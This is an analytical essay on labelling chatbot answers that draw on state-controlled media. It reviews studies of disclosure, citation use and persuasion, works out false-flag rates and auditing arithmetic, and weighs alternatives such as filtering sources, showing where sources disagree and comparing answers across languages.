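As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put a state-media label on a chatbot's answers and measured what users then believed. Results from social media are only a rough guide. A post comes from one publisher, and readers who distrust that publisher can skip it. By contrast, a chatbot's answer blends several types of source in the chatbot's own voice, and each may have influenced the answer a little or a lot.

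### The chatbot's own voice

A label on a *Global Times* post describes the outlet making the claim. When ChatGPT or Claude repeats the claim, the user may believe it because they trust the chatbot. A label describing the chatbot's source has to overcome that trust.

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested a label on the chatbot itself. They told some of their 403 American participants that the chatbot came from an American company and the rest that it came from a Chinese one. The chatbot, which was always GPT-4o, then argued against each person's view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. People who thought it was Chinese rated it lower for honesty and goodwill before the conversation, but it changed their minds as much as it changed the minds of those who thought it was American. Across all participants,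 average agreement with the chatbot's position rose from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale.

Failure to notice the label can't explain this result, though it may explain why Twitter's grey tag failed. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't recall the chatbot's name and country. But their experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference, and neither topic directly concerned China. People might have resisted a "Chinese" chatbot more if it had argued about Taiwan.

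Other kinds of disclosure do reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was promoting a policy for a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Nearly everyone who saw only the label remembered it, but they learned nothing new from it, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also reports that labels did not make written policy messages less persuasive.

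*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of source-type disclosure. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some Americans that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the other party's side. ChatGPT then tried to talk each person out of an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The message made ChatGPT 23% less persuasive than it was with no message. A stronger version, which also linked OpenAI's chief executive to the other party, made it 28% less persuasive. People who saw the stronger version wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more.

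These results suggest that a disclosure affects belief when it gives people a new reason to think an answer is slanted. "State-controlled media shaped this answer" could do that for readers who understand the term, but it might make the answer more credible to readers like the third of participants in the 2022 Twitter experiment who trusted "state-affiliated media". Americans may also react more strongly to the opposing party than to a foreign broadcaster they have never heard of. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people once about the whole model, before the conversation, whereas a source-type disclosure would come with particular answers and might appear many times a day.

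### Several sources in one answer

In an answer about Crimea, the date might come from Reuters, the casualty figures from TASS and the word "rejoined" from the model's training. A label on the whole answer would cast doubt on the Reuters date too, but if only the TASS link were labeled, users would have to work out which words came from TASS.

The model also weighs the sources before the user sees any label. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models workplace message threads in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some threads, one source described a plausible method but reported impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for its sample. Nearly every model spotted the problem when asked to review that claim alone. But when the models combined the four sources, adding impossible statistics to a claim increased its influence about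 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

Pradhan and Goley tested estimates about business and public health, so their result may not extend to news. If it does, precise but invented figures from a state outlet could carry more weight in an answer than a careful reader would give them. A label would show the user that the outlet was among the sources, but it wouldn't remove the extra weight.

Influence is also a matter of degree, so a chatbot's developer would have to decide how much of it justifies a label, whereas a platform can decide once that RT is state media. A low threshold could put the label on so many answers that users stopped reading it, while a high one would miss answers in which state media supplied one important word.

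Giving a percentage avoids the need for a threshold, but people may not understand it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), eight chatbot users described what they thought a confidence score such as "85%" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. Several switched between meanings in the same interview. They would probably have as much trouble with "state-controlled media: 5%".

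### No outlet to scroll past

The engagement results from social media apply least to chatbots, because likes, shares and follows have no close equivalent when someone asks a chatbot a private question. Much of the fall in engagement on Twitter probably came from its decision to stop recommending the labelled accounts. A chatbot's developer could do something similar by leaving state outlets out of search results, with or without a label.

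Users may still rely on an AI answer they distrust, because they need an answer. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited AI-written text about scientific papers using two interfaces. One showed ordinary citations. The other, also called PaperTrail, split the AI's answers into separate claims and showed which ones the papers supported, which they didn't, and what the answers had left out. Average trust in the AI was 4.22 on a seven-point scale with ordinary citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail. But the researchers kept about as much of the AI's text with either interface, scoring 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail on a scale where 1 means no edits.

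More than half of the researchers mentioned a lack of time, and they found PaperTrail harder to use. The system was also slow. The study measured reliance by counting changed words, so it would have missed someone who checked a sentence carefully and left it unchanged. Still, if professional researchers kept using text they had come to trust less, someone who wants a quick answer about Crimea may well do the same.

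### How people treat the sources they see

Users say they value sources but seldom open them. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people recruited at a university use Microsoft's Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, and most participants felt no need to check the citations. One participant who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme judged a cited page reliable because it came from a health service organisation, although the page was about "Sage & Thyme", a training course on how to talk to people in distress.

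Larger studies had similar results. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that even randomly chosen citations raised trust, but that trust was lower when people checked the citations. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four ways of showing sources, with 394 participants. More visible designs led people to hover over the sources more often, but people rarely clicked on them in any of the four. A state-media label that appears only after a click would therefore reach few users.

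Even visible information about sources may have little effect on trust. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medication, with source icons below it, a confidence rating, both, or neither. Trust differed only slightly between these versions, and the differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People asking about politics rarely get that feedback, so their first impression may last longer. But the experiment didn't compare types of source, and participants couldn't open the links.

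The nearest thing to a source-type label in a working chatbot comes from *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026). The researchers built two fact-checking chatbots, one limited to left-leaning American outlets and the other to right-leaning ones. Each citation had a blue or red badge showing which way the outlet leaned. The chatbots lowered trust in false headlines whether or not users thought the chatbot shared their politics. Users also followed the chatbots when they were wrong, despite the badges. Because everyone saw the badges, their effect is unknown.

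Labels can also make people less careful. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of online comments, half of which contained a fallacy. The fallacious comments averaged 2.40 out of 5 with no label, 3.35 when labelled "written by human", and 2.53 with an AI label. Ratings of the sound comments hardly changed. The human label seems to have reassured people, but the AI label didn't make them more critical. If source-type labels have similar effects, the harm from marking some answers "independent media" could outweigh the benefit of marking others "state-controlled media".

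### When most flags are false

State media probably has little influence on most answers, so even a fairly accurate disclosure system could be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose state media shaped 10 of 100 answers, and the system is right 86% of the time, both for those 10 and for the other 90. That is about as accurate as the best specially trained models were at reporting influences on short trivia answers. The system would flag about 9 answers correctly and about 13 wrongly.

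The system correctly flags 8.6 of the 10 answers. It also wrongly flags 14% of the other 90, or 12.6 answers, so about 59% of its 21.2 flags are false. The table shows how this share changes with the number of answers that state media shaped.

| Answers shaped by state media, per 100 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 13.9 | 94% |
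| 6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 72% |
| 10 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 59% |
| 16.7 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 45% |
| 50 | 43.0 | 7.0 | 14% |

The rows for 6 and 16.7 are based on *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), which found that when AI systems cited a country's own outlets, 16.7% of the citations went to state-controlled ones for questions in the country's language and 6.0% for questions in English. A citation isn't proof of influence, but if influence follows the same pattern, fewer than half of the same flagging system's flags would be wrong in the local language, compared with nearly three-quarters in English.

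If state media shaped 10 answers in 100, the system could wrongly flag only about one of the other 90 to keep false flags to one in ten. It would have to be right about those 90 answers 99% of the time. No method described so far comes close to that accuracy for political answers.

A program that labels links by their web address would raise few false alarms about who published a page, but it would miss many answers that state media shaped. Suppose it caught only 12% of them, the share that web addresses would have identified in Waight and colleagues' search for Chinese state text, and raised no false alarms. If state media shaped 10 of 100 answers, the program would flag 1.2 and leave 8.8 among the 98.8 unlabelled answers. The chance that state media shaped an unlabelled answer would then be 8.9%, barely less than the 10% chance without any labels. With the 86% system, that chance would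 be 1.8%, so its missing labels would be much more informative than its flags.

### The case for disclosure

People may want to know that a government helped shape an answer even if knowing wouldn't change their minds, just as they may want to know that a company paid for a favourable review. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require adverts to name their sponsors. This argument depends on the labels being true, because a label that is wrong more often than right doesn't help anyone make up their own mind.

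Disclosure could also help outsiders hold developers to account, and for this purpose individual labels can be much less reliable. Imagine an auditor who knows that a system flags 86% of the answers state media shaped and 14% of the rest. If it flags 21.2% of all answers, the auditor can work out the true share:

(21.2 − 14) / (86 − 14) = 10%

The auditor doesn't need to know which flags are correct. A regulator could use the same calculation to compare chatbots or languages if it knew the error rates for each.

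Publishing such figures would put pressure on developers. A company whose Turkish answers often drew on state outlets could search more widely or rank independent reporting higher, which might help users more than a label would. But it could also improve its figure by showing fewer citations or refusing political questions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures about a chatbot's purpose should be binding and auditable because they otherwise depend on what the company chooses to report. Disclosures about its sources should be binding and auditable for the same reason.

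It is uncertain how much harm labels could prevent. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly promoted a universal basic income and shifted opinions only slightly, although effects of this size could matter in a close election, according to the paper. An unintended slant from state media might shift opinions even less. But many people already have views about welfare, while few know anything about a disputed village in Ukraine, so a single answer about the village could form their whole opinion of it.

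### The risks of disclosure

A warning label can make people less likely to believe true statements. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, so the warnings helped people keep their misconceptions. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning.

State-media labels would have the same problem, because state media also publish accurate reports. If half of the answers that state media shaped were misleading, only 4.3 of the 21.2 flagged answers in the earlier example would deserve extra suspicion, and the other four-fifths would lose credibility for no good reason.

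State outlets can also avoid labels by publishing elsewhere. In ISD's audit of chatbots, ChatGPT was asked for a list of Ukrainian war crimes and cited, alongside reliable sources, a little-known Azerbaijani website that had reposted an RT article (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Grok, xAI's chatbot, linked to posts by RT journalists and by influencers who often share RT's material. A program that checked only for RT's own web address would have missed all of these. If labels drove readers away from state outlets, the outlets would have more reason to spread their articles this way.

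The list of state-linked outlets could be misused for political ends. Maristany de las Casas recommends that AI companies and other groups build a shared, regularly updated collection of state-linked sources, and that chatbots either block the Russian ones or label them with ownership details. Outsiders could check a shared list more easily than a separate one for each company. But a mistake like Twitter's label on NPR would then appear on every chatbot that used it, and a government that wanted to discredit a critical broadcaster would need to influence only one list. Governments would also disagree about what belongs on it. For example, a Chinese developer could label the BBC as state media, which would be correct under a definition based on funding.

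### Leaving sources out or showing disagreement

Some developers exclude state media instead of labelling it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian propaganda out of its training data. They justified this partly by citing EU sanctions and decisions by Latvia's media regulator, so governments helped decide what the model could learn from. Users have no labels to interpret, but they also can't see what was removed. Filtering also makes it harder for a chatbot to explain the Russian government's claims, which a user may need to understand.

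A chatbot could instead show where its sources disagree. The system in *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) checks a claim separately against Google results, Wikipedia and the medical database PubMed, then reports how strongly each supports the verdict. For Crimea, a chatbot might say that Russian state outlets write "rejoined" while Ukrainian outlets write "annexed". The user then sees who makes which claim, and the developer doesn't have to work out which source caused the answer. This approach works badly when many sites copy one report, because ten copies of a TASS article can look like ten sources that agree.

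Another option is to compare answers in different languages. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* reports a test in which GPT-4o named Vietnam as the owner of the disputed Spratly Islands when asked in English, Malay, Tagalog or Vietnamese, but China when asked in Chinese. A user who saw both answers would know not to repeat either as fact. Anyone can check such a comparison by asking the question again in the other language, without the training data or the developer's cooperation.

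But a difference between answers in different languages doesn't show what caused it. Chupilkin found that answers about Russia's war in Ukraine were more pro-Russian in the languages of countries where people view Russia more favourably and governments support Ukraine less at the UN. Ordinary writers in those countries may have caused much of this difference. Agreement between languages doesn't rule out state influence either, because Russia and China publish a great deal in English. Showing two versions side by side could also make a false one look respectable when the facts are clear, as with the Bucha massacre.

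*TruthSplit* (2026) goes further by showing how an argument looks from several political outlooks, such as libertarian and social-democratic. Its evaluation, which included a broader test with 52 people, measured whether the comparisons were useful and clear, not whether they were correct. Experts' ratings of the comparisons' quality differed by five or more points on a ten-point scale in 39% of cases. A developer who replaced source labels with political perspectives would therefore still face arguments about bias, because people could dispute whether the chatbot had described each side fairly.

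The simplest proposal is a button that opens the user's question in an ordinary search engine. Seymour and colleagues suggest it because their participants already checked important answers this way. It takes one click and requires no list of state media. However, Copilot had used a search engine to write its answers, so a user who clicks the button may find the same pages and mistake them for independent confirmation.
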